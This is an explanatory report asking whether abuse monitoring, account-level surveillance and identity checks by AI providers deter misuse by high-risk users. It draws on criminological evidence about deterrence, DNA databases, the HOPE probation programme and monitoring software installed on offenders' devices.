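# Does monitoring known high-risk users deter misuse of generative models?

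## What is meant by monitoring high-risk users and deterring them?

Generative AI models produce text, images, sound or computer code in response to a prompt. Most people reach the strongest models through a service that a company runs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. A small share of these users want help with fraud, hacking, sexual images of children or violence. The companies monitor for such misuse, close the accounts of people who break the rules, and have begun to ask some users to prove who they are. One hope is that these measures will deter misuse. In criminology, deterrence means that people refrain from an act because they fear detection and punishment.

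No published study has measured whether monitoring deters the people most likely to misuse a model. Deterrence is hard to measure because providers report the misuse they catch, not the misuse that people considered and then dropped. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) consists of case studies of operations that the company detected. Systematic data on the frequency and severity of completed AI-enabled crime also remain limited, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in part because embarrassed victims do not report it. The nearest evidence comes from other settings, where researchers could follow people who knew they were being watched, such as convicted offenders with monitoring software on their phones or people whose DNA the police hold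 on file.

### Services, accounts and downloaded models

A model's weights are the numbers that turn a prompt into an answer. On a hosted service the weights stay on the provider's computers. The user's prompt travels there, the model runs, and the answer travels back, so every exchange passes through machines on which the company can store it, scan it or block it. An open-weight model works differently. Anyone can download the weights and run them at home, where the developer sees nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that users can strip the safeguards from such a model much more easily, and that a developer who has released weights can never recall them. (A company that hosts an open-weight model for others can still monitor its own customers.)

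An account is the record a service keeps of one customer's activity, including the login, the prompt history and perhaps a payment card. An account does not always correspond to one person. Someone with two email addresses can often open two accounts, and a business that buys access through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model, may submit prompts from thousands of its own customers under a single account.

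### The three measures

*Abuse monitoring* is a provider's automated and human review of prompts and outputs for violations of its rules. Google uses both kinds of review and, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, keeps API prompts and outputs for 55 days for this purpose. However, for some models, Google Cloud by default exempts customers with a separately negotiated contract, called a master agreement, from human review of flagged prompts.

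*Account-level surveillance* means reviewing the whole history of an account, or of several linked accounts, rather than single requests. Providers do this because a user can split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. Anthropic, for example, warns API customers when violations across their entire account reach certain thresholds, and lists repeated violations among its reasons for a ban.

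*Identity checks* borrow the banking rule called "know your customer", or KYC. The provider verifies who somebody is before or during service. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a request for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, so far only for "a few use cases", with a parallel check for businesses. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* also mentions occasional requests for government ID. These checks attach a name to the account so that any misuse found by monitoring can be linked to a person, but they don't detect misuse themselves.

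### How watching people can reduce harm

A man who uses a chatbot to write messages for a romance scam might stop because he expects the provider to notice and the police to come to his door. This is deterrence. The provider might instead close his account and leave him with no replacement tool. This is incapacitation, which prevents misuse by removing the means or opportunity, whether or not the person fears being caught. Or a reviewer might read his prompts early enough for staff to warn the target, or for police to visit him, before any money moves. In that case, monitoring helps by letting other people act sooner.

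In criminal justice, incapacitation mostly means prison. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, defines it as the crimes averted by physically isolating offenders while they serve their sentences. Closing an account is a much weaker form of incapacitation. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of the person who later carried out the attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that OpenAI discovered only after the name became public that the person had used a second account. She also wrote that under its revised criteria the company would now refer the banned account to the police, which is an example of the alarm function.

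Deterrence and detection partly conflict. Monitoring deters only people who believe someone is watching, and a stronger belief deters them more. It detects misuse best when people have forgotten about it and write freely. A provider that advertises its monitoring may therefore deter more misuse but detect less of it, so a fall in alarming conversations after such an announcement would be hard to interpret.

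Criminologists distinguish general deterrence, which Nagin defines as the effect of the threat of punishment, from specific deterrence, the effect of experiencing punishment on the person punished. In his reading of the evidence, the experience of prison leaves later offending unchanged or slightly increases it. A monitored offender falls under both categories, because he has already been punished and now also faces a higher risk of detection than someone who is not monitored. When people say that monitoring deters him, they usually mean the effect of this higher risk, which can deter him even if the earlier punishment did not.

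Deterring everyone else, known as general deterrence, is harder for AI companies. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026), which applies the theory to online platforms, describes general deterrence as relying on making the consequences widely known. Unlike a police car on a street corner, which anyone passing can see, a ban is a private notice to one user, so other would-be misusers have to learn of it from usage policies, published totals or the news. They respond to perceived risk, meaning their own guess at the chance of getting caught, which may be far from the true figure. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the research arm of the US Department of Justice, also treats perception as central to how police deter crime, and rates the certainty of being caught as a far stronger deterrent than the severity of the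 punishment.

### The supervised offender and the banned user

A known high-risk user here is a person watched more closely because of past conduct, such as a conviction, an earlier ban or a run of flagged prompts. Courts have a fairly settled way of identifying high-risk people, who need not have been convicted. In England and Wales, according to the College of Policing's *Court orders and notices*, a sexual risk order can restrict someone who has not been convicted of a listed sexual offence but poses a risk of sexual harm. AI companies have nothing so formal. O'Leary's letter uses the terms "repeat policy violators" and "the highest risk offenders" without defining either, and Anthropic's reasons for a ban include signing up from an unsupported country, so a banned user is not necessarily dangerous.

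Much of the available evidence concerns offenders under court supervision, who differ from banned or flagged users of an AI service first in how much they know about the monitoring. The U.S. Courts' *Cybercrime-Related Conditions*, which guides federal judges and probation officers, calls for officers to explain the programme when supervision begins. Offenders must disclose every computer, phone and games console they can access, list all online accounts except financial and medical ones, and ask before acquiring another device. Under the usual monitored condition, the probation office also installs software on the approved machines. In England and Wales, the CPS's *Rape and Sexual Offences*, guidance from the national prosecution service, suggests terms for a sexual harm prevention order that forbid the offender to bypass monitoring software or browse in private mode. Offenders under such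 an order therefore know about the monitoring. AI users have accepted terms of service that they probably never read, and may first learn of the monitoring when they receive a warning, which Google sends only after it has confirmed a violation.

Supervised offenders and AI users also differ in what they can lose. Breaching a sexual harm prevention order carries up to five years in prison, and the orders themselves last from five years to an indefinite term. In the US federal system, a court can extend or revoke a term of supervised release, as Doyle (2021) notes in *Supervised Release (Parole)*. An AI user usually risks only an account. Losing it can be serious, since Google's penalties may extend to a person's whole Google account and a programmer may depend on the service for work, but many people can switch to a rival service within minutes. The risk is much greater when the misuse is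 itself a crime and the provider reports it. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they become aware of, so a user who uploads it may face prosecution.

Monitoring by an AI provider differs most from court supervision in identification. A court knows the offender's name and makes a particular officer responsible for him, while the provider may know only an email address. If a banned user returns under another address, the provider doesn't know that the user is high-risk until something links the two accounts, as the Tumbler Ridge case showed. The provider is better placed than a probation officer in that it sees every prompt on its own service. Monitoring software covers only the devices it is installed on, and according to the federal guidance, Linux machines and games consoles cannot practically be monitored. In the deterrence literature, certainty is the probability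 that an act will be detected *and* its author identified. Hosted AI services may do well on detection and badly on identification, and the product of the two matters to a person deciding whether to risk misuse. Results from supervised offenders, who face high stakes under their own names, probably overstate how much the same monitoring would deter anonymous users with little to lose.

### Why the number of people caught can mislead

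Suppose that users of a service attempt 1,000 scams in a month and the provider's detector catches 10% of them, so the provider records 100. The provider then installs a better detector that catches 30%. Users hear about it and attempts drop to 700 a month, of which the provider records 210. Misuse has fallen by 30%, but the published count has more than doubled.

The recorded number of offences is *R* = *N* × *p*, where *N* is the true number and *p* is the probability of detection. *R* rises whenever *p* grows by a larger factor than *N* shrinks. If detection tripled, attempts would have to fall from 1,000 to below 333 for the recorded number to fall. The recorded number can also fall when no one has been deterred. If users learn to disguise their prompts so that the old detector catches 5% instead of 10%, the same 1,000 attempts produce only 50 recorded offences, and the provider may wrongly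 conclude that monitoring deterred misuse.

Anker, Doleac and Landersø explain in *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders* that researchers using police data can see that someone has offended only if the police identify that person, and a DNA database makes identification more likely. In her earlier work on US databases, Doleac therefore treated her estimates as lower bounds on the true deterrent effect.

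Report counts have already misled the public about AI. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the US tipline for child sexual exploitation, counted 67,000 reports linked to generative AI in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Newspapers and senators took the early 2025 figures as evidence of a surge in AI-generated abuse images. But NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* attributes more than 1.1 million of the year's reports to Amazon, which had been scanning its AI training data. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* relays Amazon's statement that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material, and adds that the company had set its scanner so loosely that many matches were false. Reports of child sex trafficking also rose by 323% in 2025, after a 2024 law made them compulsory.

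Anthropic's figures have the same weakness. The table draws on the 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions of the company's transparency page, *System Trust and Reporting*.

| Half-year | Accounts banned | Rules whose breach can bring a ban | Child abuse material reported to NCMEC | Means of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Jun 2025 | 690,000 | Usage policy | 613 pieces of content | Matching against known images |
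| Jul–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | Usage policy, terms of service, region rules | 5,005 pieces of content | Matching, plus machine-learning classifiers |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | 11.4 million | Usage policy, terms of service, region rules | 15,079 reports | Matching, plus machine-learning classifiers |

The rules, the detectors and the unit of counting all changed over this period. The series also does not rise smoothly, since Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) gives 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024. The nearly eightfold jump in 2026 could reflect more misuse, more users, better detection, more sign-ups from blocked countries, or banned people registering repeatedly, so it is not evidence for or against deterrence.

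To separate deterrence from detection, a study has to vary one while holding the other constant. Anker and colleagues did this using the timing of charges. A Danish laboratory needed about four weeks to process a DNA sample from a crime scene, so a charge that police filed within days of an offence could not have come from a database match. Registration in the DNA database could therefore change the number of these fast charges only by changing behaviour, whereas slow charges reflected both effects. For a fair comparison, the researchers used a 2005 reform that sharply raised the odds of registration, comparing people charged after it with similar people charged shortly before.

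An AI provider could measure the same thing more simply by running one detector over all accounts with earlier violations, telling a random half of their owners that they are under closer watch, and comparing the rates of new violations. Since detection is the same for both halves, a gap between them would come from the warning. But some of those warned might hide their misuse better instead of stopping, so the trial would also need a measure that doesn't come from the provider's own detector, such as victim complaints or arrests.

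## Does the chance of being caught matter more than the punishment?

Whether people misbehave while someone is watching depends partly on what they expect to gain and lose. The usual starting point is a model that the economist Gary Becker published in 1968, which treats crime as a choice like any other. In its simplest form, a person offends if

*G* > *p* × *S*

where *G* is the gain from the offence, *p* is the probability of being caught and *S* is the cost of being caught, with *G* and *S* in the same unit. The product *p* × *S* is the expected cost. Durlauf and Nagin (2009), in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*, compare the decision to buying a lottery ticket.

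Suppose a scam would bring in $1,000. The scammer has a 10% chance of being caught, which would cost him $8,000, so his expected cost is $800 and he goes ahead. If the police double his chance of being caught to 20%, or legislators instead double the penalty to $16,000, the expected cost rises to $1,600 and the scam no longer pays. A risk-neutral scammer, who cares only about the average outcome, would respond to both changes in the same way. *Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects* quotes the economist Gordon Tullock, who asked why it should matter whether a criminal faces a one-in-100 chance of a year in prison or a one-in-1,000 chance of ten years, which both average out at under four days.

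Becker went further and concluded that governments should catch few people and punish them harshly. Durlauf and Nagin explain that if the state lowers the chance of being caught and lengthens sentences to keep the expected sentence constant, it saves money on police. If would-be offenders dislike risk, the rarer but harsher sentence also deters more of them, so prisons cost less too. Most of the evidence from actual crime suggests instead that the chance of being caught matters more than the length of the sentence.

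### Risk, time and the cost of an arrest

The answer depends on the offender's attitude to risk. A 20% chance of losing $4,500 and a 10% chance of losing $9,000 carry the same expected loss, $900. Suppose a man with $10,000 is tempted by a scam worth $1,200, and he values his wealth by its square root, so each extra dollar matters a little less to him than the one before. If he stays honest, his score is √10,000 = 100. Under the first threat, offending scores 0.8 × √11,200 + 0.2 × √6,700, or about 101.0, so he goes ahead. Under the second, it scores 0.9 × √11,200 + 0.1 × √2,200, or about 99.9, so the harsher but less likely punishment deters him.

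Someone who enjoys risk does the opposite. If his utility is the square of his wealth, the 20% threat deters him from attempting a $700 scam, but the 10% threat does not. In Becker's model, the simplest explanation for why some offenders respond more to the chance of being caught than to the punishment is that they like risk. Many economists drew that conclusion from crime statistics, but *Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects* argues that city or state crime rates cannot show any individual's taste for risk.

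Impatience is another possible explanation. Suppose someone cares about each coming year only 80% as much as the year before it. A ten-year sentence weighs on him today like about 4.5 years, and a twenty-year sentence like about 4.9. Doubling the sentence therefore adds only about a tenth to its weight, while doubling the chance of serving ten years doubles the weight. Someone this impatient would barely notice an increase in an already long sentence, but would notice a few days in jail next week.

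An arrest also harms a person, whatever the court later decides. Nagin points to censure by family and friends and the loss of social and economic standing, which may far outweigh the formal penalty. Suppose this harm is equivalent to losing $6,000 and the fine is $2,000. Doubling the fine raises *S*, and so the expected cost, by a quarter, while doubling *p* doubles the expected cost. The advantage of certainty should be smaller for known offenders because, as Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017) notes in summarising the economic literature, repeat offenders have already suffered the informal consequences of the criminal label. A banned user with an anonymous account may never have faced them.

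### More police or longer sentences

The evidence that the chance of being caught matters comes mainly from studies of police numbers. In *Criminal Deterrence*, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) reviewed about twenty years of economic research and found considerable evidence that crime responds to police, and far less that it responds to the severity of punishment. A 10% increase in police is associated with about 1% to 10% less crime, depending on the study and the offence.

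Nagin gives most weight to abrupt changes in policing that had nothing to do with the crime rate, because places with more crime tend to hire more officers, which makes simple comparisons between cities misleading. In September 1944, German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force. Robbery and other street crimes rose sharply, but fraud rose less. That difference matters for AI services, where fraud is a common form of misuse and there is no visible patrol to remove. In Washington, the terrorism alert level rose from "elevated" to "high" and fell back four times between March 2002 and July 2003. Police presence on the Mall grew by perhaps half during the high alerts, and recorded crime there fell by a statistically significant amount.

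Randomised experiments also support this. In Minneapolis, 3% of addresses and intersections produced half of all calls to the police. Researchers roughly doubled patrols at randomly chosen hot spots, and total crime calls there fell by 6% to 13% compared with the other hot spots. The effect was clear but modest for twice the patrols. The College of Policing's *What stops people offending?* also cites a meta-analysis of 40 studies in which the risk of being caught deterred members of the public, whatever punishment followed. In their Danish DNA study, Anker and colleagues estimated that a 1% higher chance of detection cuts crime by more than 2%.

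Nagin singles out five studies of imprisonment as convincing, and their results are mixed. Two concern the age at which young people pass from juvenile to adult courts and face much tougher punishment. In Florida, Lee and McCrary found a sudden drop in offending at the 18th birthday, but it was too small to distinguish from zero. Using a national survey, Hjalmarsson found that young men's estimates of their chance of jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points when they reached adult age, but their self-reported crime did not convincingly change. In a third study, Raphael and Ludwig examined Project Exile in Richmond, Virginia, which moved gun cases against people with felony records into federal courts with far longer sentences. They compared Richmond with similar cities, and adults with juveniles, and found no apparent deterrent effect.

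California's "three strikes" law did deter crime. Helland and Tabarrok compared people with two convictions for serious felonies, who faced 25 years or more for a third, with people who had been tried for a second serious felony but convicted of a lesser offense. The groups were similar in age, race and time already served, but arrest rates were about 20% lower among those with two strikes. Because they were known offenders facing a specific threat, they resemble monitored users more than the general public does. But the threatened punishment was severe, and the researchers estimated that the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than preventing the crimes was worth.

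In the fifth study, Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski ran a randomised trial of ways to make people pay court-ordered fines. They found that the imminent threat of jail worked strongly, even when the stay would be short, and called this "the miracle of the cells". The threat worked because jail was nearly certain for those who didn't pay, and unpleasant. Nagin concludes that a consequence must be unpleasant enough to matter, but need not be extremely harsh.

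### Which probability matters

"Certainty of punishment" is the chance that police catch the offender, prosecutors charge him, a court convicts him, and a judge imposes a sentence. In the simple model the probabilities of these steps multiply, so raising the conviction rate from 40% to 80% should deter as much as doubling the arrest rate.

Nagin's reviews led him to limit the claim about certainty to the chance of being caught. He points out that almost all the evidence concerns that chance, and that the research on police and on perceived risk does not cover policies that make prison more likely after an arrest. NIJ goes further, writing that there is no evidence of a greater deterrent effect when conviction or imprisonment becomes more likely. This lack of evidence does not show that the later steps don't matter. Hjalmarsson's study, one of the few pieces of direct evidence, does suggest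 that young men who think jail is more likely do not necessarily offend less.

Nagin also distinguishes two ways police raise the risk of capture. They act as "apprehension agents" when they pursue people after an offence, and as "sentinels" when their presence makes a potential crime look too risky to try. He considers the sentinel role the main source of deterrence. Studies found that rapid response to emergency calls did not improve arrests, perhaps because most calls come well after the offender has left. Better investigations probably add little to the risk of capture either. A system that immediately and visibly refuses a harmful request is more like a sentinel than a review that leads to a ban weeks later, though the comparison is imperfect because refusal also prevents the act directly.

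### The case for severity

Mendes and McDonald, in *Putting Severity of Punishment Back in the Deterrence Package*, think that researchers have dismissed severity because of a statistical mistake. They start from an offender who faces a 40% chance of arrest, a 50% chance of conviction if arrested, and a ten-year sentence. His expected sentence is 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 2 years. If any of the three numbers is zero, the expected sentence is zero too. They therefore think that if severity has no effect, deterrence theory is false.

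Many studies nevertheless add the three elements together, using an equation of this kind:

crime rate = *a* + *b*₁ × arrest rate + *b*₂ × conviction rate + *b*₃ × average sentence

*b*₃ measures the effect of longer sentences regardless of how many offenders the police arrest. But in deterrence theory that effect depends on arrests, since a long sentence should deter no one if nobody ever serves it. Mendes and McDonald surveyed 39 analyses in 33 published studies. Analyses that added the elements of deterrence together almost never found an effect of severity, while those that multiplied them usually did, and 28 results fitted this pattern.

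Their argument works against anyone who thinks that punishment can be zero, but Nagin doesn't think so, as his reading of the unpaid-fines trial makes clear. The policy dispute is about increases in punishment, such as whether a sixth year in prison deters someone whom five years did not. A multiplicative model is compatible with the extra year having little effect if people discount the future. A better equation also can't fix the problems in the older data. Durlauf and Nagin explain that crime rates and sanctions influence each other, so a correlation between them does not show which caused which. They add that errors in counting crimes can create a false link between certainty and low crime, because the crime rate is calculated by dividing recorded crimes by population, while certainty is calculated by dividing prison admissions by recorded crimes. If the police record too many crimes,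 the crime rate looks higher and certainty looks lower than they are. Certainty's larger apparent effect in early studies may therefore be partly an artefact, and the recent evidence from sudden changes in policing deserves more weight.

Laboratory experiments avoid these problems because the researcher sets both the chance of being caught and the penalty. In *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, Friesen (2009) gave 139 students in Queensland thirty rounds in which they could pay to comply with a regulation or break it and risk an inspection and a fine. She varied the inspection rate and the fine while keeping their product, the expected fine, constant. In the sixteen rounds where compliance cost more than the expected fine, raising the chance of inspection by one percentage point, with a matching cut in the fine, lowered the probability of compliance by slightly less than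 one percentage point, so severity was the stronger deterrent. In the ten rounds where compliance cost less than the expected fine, she found no consistent difference.

Friesen also measured the students' attitudes to risk by having them choose between safer and riskier lotteries. About 83% were risk-averse and only 4% liked risk, so their behaviour broadly fits Becker's theory. Offenders may be different. In an earlier experiment that Friesen describes, Block and Gerety had students and prisoners play a game about illegal price-fixing. The students responded more to higher fines, and the prisoners more to a higher probability of detection. However, Block and Gerety's own test of risk attitudes found no difference between the groups, and nobody had replicated the difference in responses when Friesen wrote.

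Results from other games are mixed. In *Theft and Deterrence*, Harbaugh, Mocan and Visser (2011) let high school and college students anonymously steal real money from each other. Students stole less when the chance of detection or the penalty was higher, and raising the chance of detection had a larger effect when the penalty was bigger, much as the multiplicative model predicts.

In *A Random Shock Is Not Random Assignment* (2016), Engel, whose earlier work with Nagin had documented effects of severity, gave 144 participants in Hamburg 20 tokens each and let them take tokens from someone else. Thieves were caught 37.5% of the time and fined 1.66 tokens per stolen token under one regime, and caught 50% of the time and fined one token per stolen token under the other. Those who were caught also forfeited what they had taken, so theft broke even on average in both regimes. In the first round,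 before anyone had experience, theft did not differ between the regimes. Over the first eight rounds, certainty reduced the frequency of theft according to one statistical method but not according to a more suitable one, so Engel called the effect dubious.

Engel then switched the regimes. Participants who moved to more certain but milder punishment stole less often, though the evidence for this was weaker, and took more when they did steal. Engel warns that people's first reaction to a sudden change in enforcement may differ from how they behave once they are used to it. Much of the best evidence on policing comes from such changes. A provider that announces stricter monitoring and sees misuse drop within a month would likewise not know whether the drop would last.

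Laboratory games and studies of real crime may give different results because the games remove two of the reasons that the chance of being caught matters more than the punishment in real life. Players are fined within the session, so impatience hardly matters, and nobody loses a job or a friend when the computer checks them. Attitudes to risk still matter, and they make cautious students respond more to the size of the fine than to the chance of being caught. Players also know the exact odds, which real offenders do not.

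### How people estimate the odds

A higher chance of being caught can deter only people who notice it, and researchers disagree about how much people notice. *Arrested Development* lists several studies that compared actual and perceived risks of punishment, and reports that none found any relationship. But the review *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime* reports that people know roughly which punishments the law allows and react to changes in enforcement, particularly for behaviour that concerns them personally. Both can be true, since someone who never drives drunk has little reason to track the number of roadside breath tests. The same review adds that the link between perceived risk and behaviour weakens in emotionally or socially charged situations.

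People also learn about the risk of being caught from what happens to them. In the "Bayesian" account, named after the rule for revising beliefs given new evidence, they start with an estimate and adjust it after each experience. Suppose a young man has committed ten offences and the police have caught him twice, so he puts the risk at 20%. If they catch him the next time, his estimate rises to 27% (3 in 11). If he gets away with it, his estimate falls to 18%. If he had instead been caught 20 times in 100 offences, one more arrest would raise his estimate only to 20.8%, and one more offence without arrest would lower it only to 19.8%.

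Matsueda, Kreager and Huizinga found this kind of learning among high-risk young people in Denver. *Testing a Bayesian Learning Theory of Deterrence Among Serious Juvenile Offenders* (Anwar and Loughran, 2011) found that arrested offenders put their chance of being caught 6.3% higher than they would have without the arrest. More experienced offenders reacted less. An arrest for an aggressive crime also raised the perceived risk of crimes committed for money, though perhaps by slightly less.

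By the same reasoning, each undetected misuse should lower a user's estimate of the chance of being caught. If a service detects one misuse in ten, the user faces no consequences the other nine times. A ban may therefore frighten a beginner but have little effect on a practised offender, whom the provider most wants to deter.

Evidence on serious young offenders supports the view that perceived risk matters and that harsher punishment deters weakly. *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents* (Loughran, Brame and colleagues, 2015) uses data on 1,354 young people in Philadelphia and Phoenix, followed for seven years after conviction. Those sent to institutions averaged 1.2 new arrests a year, against 0.63 for those on probation, but judges send the riskiest offenders to custody. Once the researchers matched similar offenders, the difference essentially disappeared, and longer stays brought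 no further reduction in offending. Reoffending was strongly tied to how certain these young people were that the police would arrest them. Loughran and colleagues also suggest that keeping the probability of detection ambiguous might deter by raising the perceived risk. That would be a reason for providers to advertise their monitoring without revealing how well it works.

Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, a review for a US defence research project, ranks the perceived certainty of punishment as the most important factor in deterrence, followed by its speed and then its severity. However, he calls the effects of deterrence weak overall. In one study of drug laws he cites, differences in perceived risk explained about 5% of the variation in drug use. He also reports that a publicised crackdown on drunk driving reduced the offence only until drivers realised that the true risk remained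 low. His own research found that people's belief in an authority's right to make rules influences their behaviour more than the threat of punishment does.

Tyler cites an estimate that risks of being caught below about 30% have little or no effect on behaviour. If so, a provider that raised detection of a type of misuse from 5% to 15% would deter almost no one. Mapping Ignorance describes an opposing argument that people tend to overestimate rare events, so when the perceived chance of detection is very low, even a small increase may change behaviour a great deal. The 30% estimate is a reason to concentrate monitoring on selected people, as Tyler recommends, because nobody can keep the risk above that level for the whole public.

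### Swift, certain and mild punishment

Judge Steven Alm put much of this into practice in Honolulu in 2004, when he began Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE). People on probation phoned a hotline every weekday to find out whether they had to take a drug test that day. If they failed a test or missed an appointment, they soon faced a hearing and usually a few days in jail. Alm had warned them of this in open court.

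Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman's 2009 evaluation of HOPE was a randomised trial of 493 probationers. After a year, police had arrested 21% of the HOPE group for new crimes, compared with 47% of those on ordinary probation. The HOPE group failed 13% of their drug tests, and the comparison group failed 46%. Few programmes for known offenders have reported differences this large. Many other American courts copied the model.

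The US Department of Justice then funded a larger trial with more than 1,500 probationers in four counties across Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. Pamela Lattimore and colleagues reported in 2016 that, over an average of about 650 days, HOPE made no significant difference to arrests overall, and only drug-related arrests fell.

Supporters and critics explained the gap differently. HOPE may have been a bigger change in Honolulu, where ordinary probation had let people break the rules many times before anything happened. Supporters also pointed to Alm, whose personal authority and evident goodwill other judges could not simply copy. Critics doubted that close supervision and threats can do much for people whose offending has other causes, such as addiction.

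The exception for drug arrests suggests a further explanation. HOPE's urine tests made drug use much easier to detect, but the risk of arrest for burglary or assault still depended on ordinary police work. In terms of the model, the programme raised *p* for drug offences and left it largely unchanged for the others.

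## Does monitoring software on offenders' devices reduce reoffending?

Remote monitoring software makes convicted people more likely to be caught if they misuse a computer or phone, much as Hawaii's urine tests made drug use more likely to be detected. It is the closest existing parallel to abuse monitoring on an AI service, since in both cases a program checks what someone types for warning signs and passes anything suspicious to a human reviewer. British police have used such software since about 2010, mostly on people convicted of sexual offences against children, and it clearly catches some of them breaking the rules. But no published study seems to have compared reoffending rates between monitored offenders and similar offenders without the software, so nobody knows how many it deters.

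### From a court order to an alert

In England and Wales, monitoring usually starts with a sexual harm prevention order. A court can make one only if the offender poses a risk of sexual harm and the order is necessary to protect people from it (Peters, 2024, *Sexual Harm Prevention Orders*). According to Dorset Police's *Freedom of Information (FOI) Act request* (2025), an order usually gives the offender three days to tell the police about a new device. Some offenders have no order but have left prison on licence, meaning they must follow certain conditions in the community. The probation service can ask for monitoring software if one of those conditions allows it. Offenders with neither can volunteer for monitoring.

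In the US federal system, a judge can make monitoring a condition of supervised release, the supervision that follows a prison sentence. The federal appeals ruling *United States v. McAdam* (Second Circuit, 2026) quotes one such condition in full. Robert McAdam had travelled from Vermont to New York to have sex with someone he believed to be a 15-year-old girl, and received 46 months in prison and 15 years of supervised release. He may not use any computer or internet-capable device unless he joins the Computer and Internet Monitoring Program or gets permission from the court or the probation office. Under the programme, which he must pay for, probation officers can install monitoring software, physically block a device's ports, visit unannounced and demand his passwords.

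The appeals court upheld the monitoring, since McAdam had committed his offence largely online. It struck a sentence that let probation officers limit him to one device, because only a judge can make that decision. Courts seem more comfortable with monitoring than with outright bans. The Federal Docket's *United States v. Bycroft (10th Cir. Oct. 2025)* (2025) describes an October 2025 decision in which another appeals court faulted a lifetime ban on using internet-connected computers without an officer's written approval, because the trial judge had not properly explained it. McAdam's trial judge had observed that he was unlikely to find a job that kept him away from computers.

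In Dorset, a police officer installs the monitoring software on the offender's device. In eastern Tennessee, according to the U.S. Probation Office's *Cybercrime*, the offender first runs diagnostic tests through a website, waits for a reply, and may then have to install the software himself. Under U.S. Courts guidance, officers first search a device for forbidden material and for programs or settings that would interfere with monitoring. They later return unannounced to check that the software still works and that nobody has tampered with the device.

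The software runs constantly in the background. When it detects a violation, it sends a screenshot to a secure server, where staff can view it remotely. The program that Surrey Police tried in an early pilot searched for particular words and phrases, but newer programs do more. *Force using new software app to monitor sex offenders' online behaviour* (Jacques, 2021) describes an app in Nottinghamshire that looks for words, images and behaviour that would breach an order, such as sexualised chat on a forum or watching pornography. The American program SCOUT records the person's keystrokes and location, captures screenshots, and alerts a probation officer to certain keywords.

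An officer has to decide what an alert means, because a word like "sex" can appear in a news story, a message to a doctor or an attempt to groom a child. The screenshot helps the officer tell these apart. Even a true match may involve something that is legal for most adults, such as watching pornography, which another of McAdam's conditions forbids. If the officer considers the breach serious, he can seek a new charge in England. In the US, he can ask the court to tighten the conditions or send the person back to prison. US officers can also respond with more treatment or closer supervision without going back to court.

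Breaching an order does not always lead to prison. In *R v Michael Jordan* (National Archives), a man breached his order by failing to disclose a Pinterest account and deleting the search history on his mother's computer. In 2020 a court gave him a six-month suspended sentence, unpaid work and a new order of indefinite length. In 2025 he pleaded guilty to breaching the new order by deleting material from his phone.

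In a recent Essex case, Adam Evans was under a sexual harm prevention order after a conviction for attempted child sexual offences. In September 2025, according to Essex Police, the software on his device alerted officers that someone had accessed indecent images through an AI application. He later went to prison for making indecent images of children with an AI-enabled app. The software detected the misuse, as it is sold to do, but the order and the monitoring had not deterred him.

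### How many people it covers, and what it costs

British police adopted the software quickly. *One of the tools in the toolbox*, a 2021 University of Bedfordshire doctoral thesis, reports that 17 of the UK's 45 police forces used it at the time of the research. Smoothwall's *Offender Monitoring for UK Police Forces*, a sales page for the program eSafe, now reports use by 37 of 44 forces on more than 7,500 registered sex offenders. The sources count forces slightly differently, and Smoothwall has an interest in looking popular, but the growth is probably real.

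The software does not replace officers. Smoothwall puts the usual caseload at 80 to 100 registered offenders per manager. In Nottinghamshire, where one team managed about 1,300 people, the detective in charge expected the app to create "considerable extra work". A government grant paid for the app, and the force also hired a civilian IT specialist to help officers investigate offenders' devices.

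A leak in September 2025 revealed more about the scale of monitoring in the United States than any official publication. A hacker stole data from RemoteCOM, the company behind SCOUT, whose customers include probation and parole officers in 49 states. Hackread's *Hack of US Surveillance Provider RemoteCOM Exposes Court Data* reports that one file covered nearly 14,000 people who were or had been monitored and contained more than 380,000 alerts sent to officers. That is about 27 alerts per person, though the period is unclear. The people in the file faced accusations ranging from sexual offences to fraud, hacking and terrorism, and some had not yet stood trial (Malwarebytes, *Sex offenders, terrorists, drug dealers, exposed in spyware breach*, 2025).

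RemoteCOM's clients paid $50 to set up each computer, $30 for each phone and $35 a month for each device, according to an information sheet in the leaked data. Someone with one laptop and one phone would pay $920 in the first year. The monthly fees alone would come to $12,600 over a 15-year term like McAdam's. Under the U.S. Courts guidance, a judge can order the offender to pay the full cost or only what he can afford.

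The leak created another risk, because the stolen file listed home addresses next to criminal charges, which could help vigilantes find the people in it. A second file named 6,896 officers. In *Company that sells software for monitoring sex offenders, terrorists, and hackers*, RemoteCOM told Dissent (2025) that the intruder had reached "contact information only", although press reports also describe charges and alerts. The journalist who broke the story checked one record by phone, and the sister of a man charged with terrorism confirmed that RemoteCOM's software had been on his phone. The data also showed that an officer had SCOUT installed on the phones of a fiancé and a sister-in-law.

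### What researchers have studied

In Surrey Police's six-month pilot, six officers supervised the participants. The researchers who assessed the pilot saw potential in the software for detecting risky behaviour and for noticing and encouraging healthy computer use. They presented the software as an addition to ordinary supervision. Six months is too short to learn much about reconviction, which often comes long after the offence.

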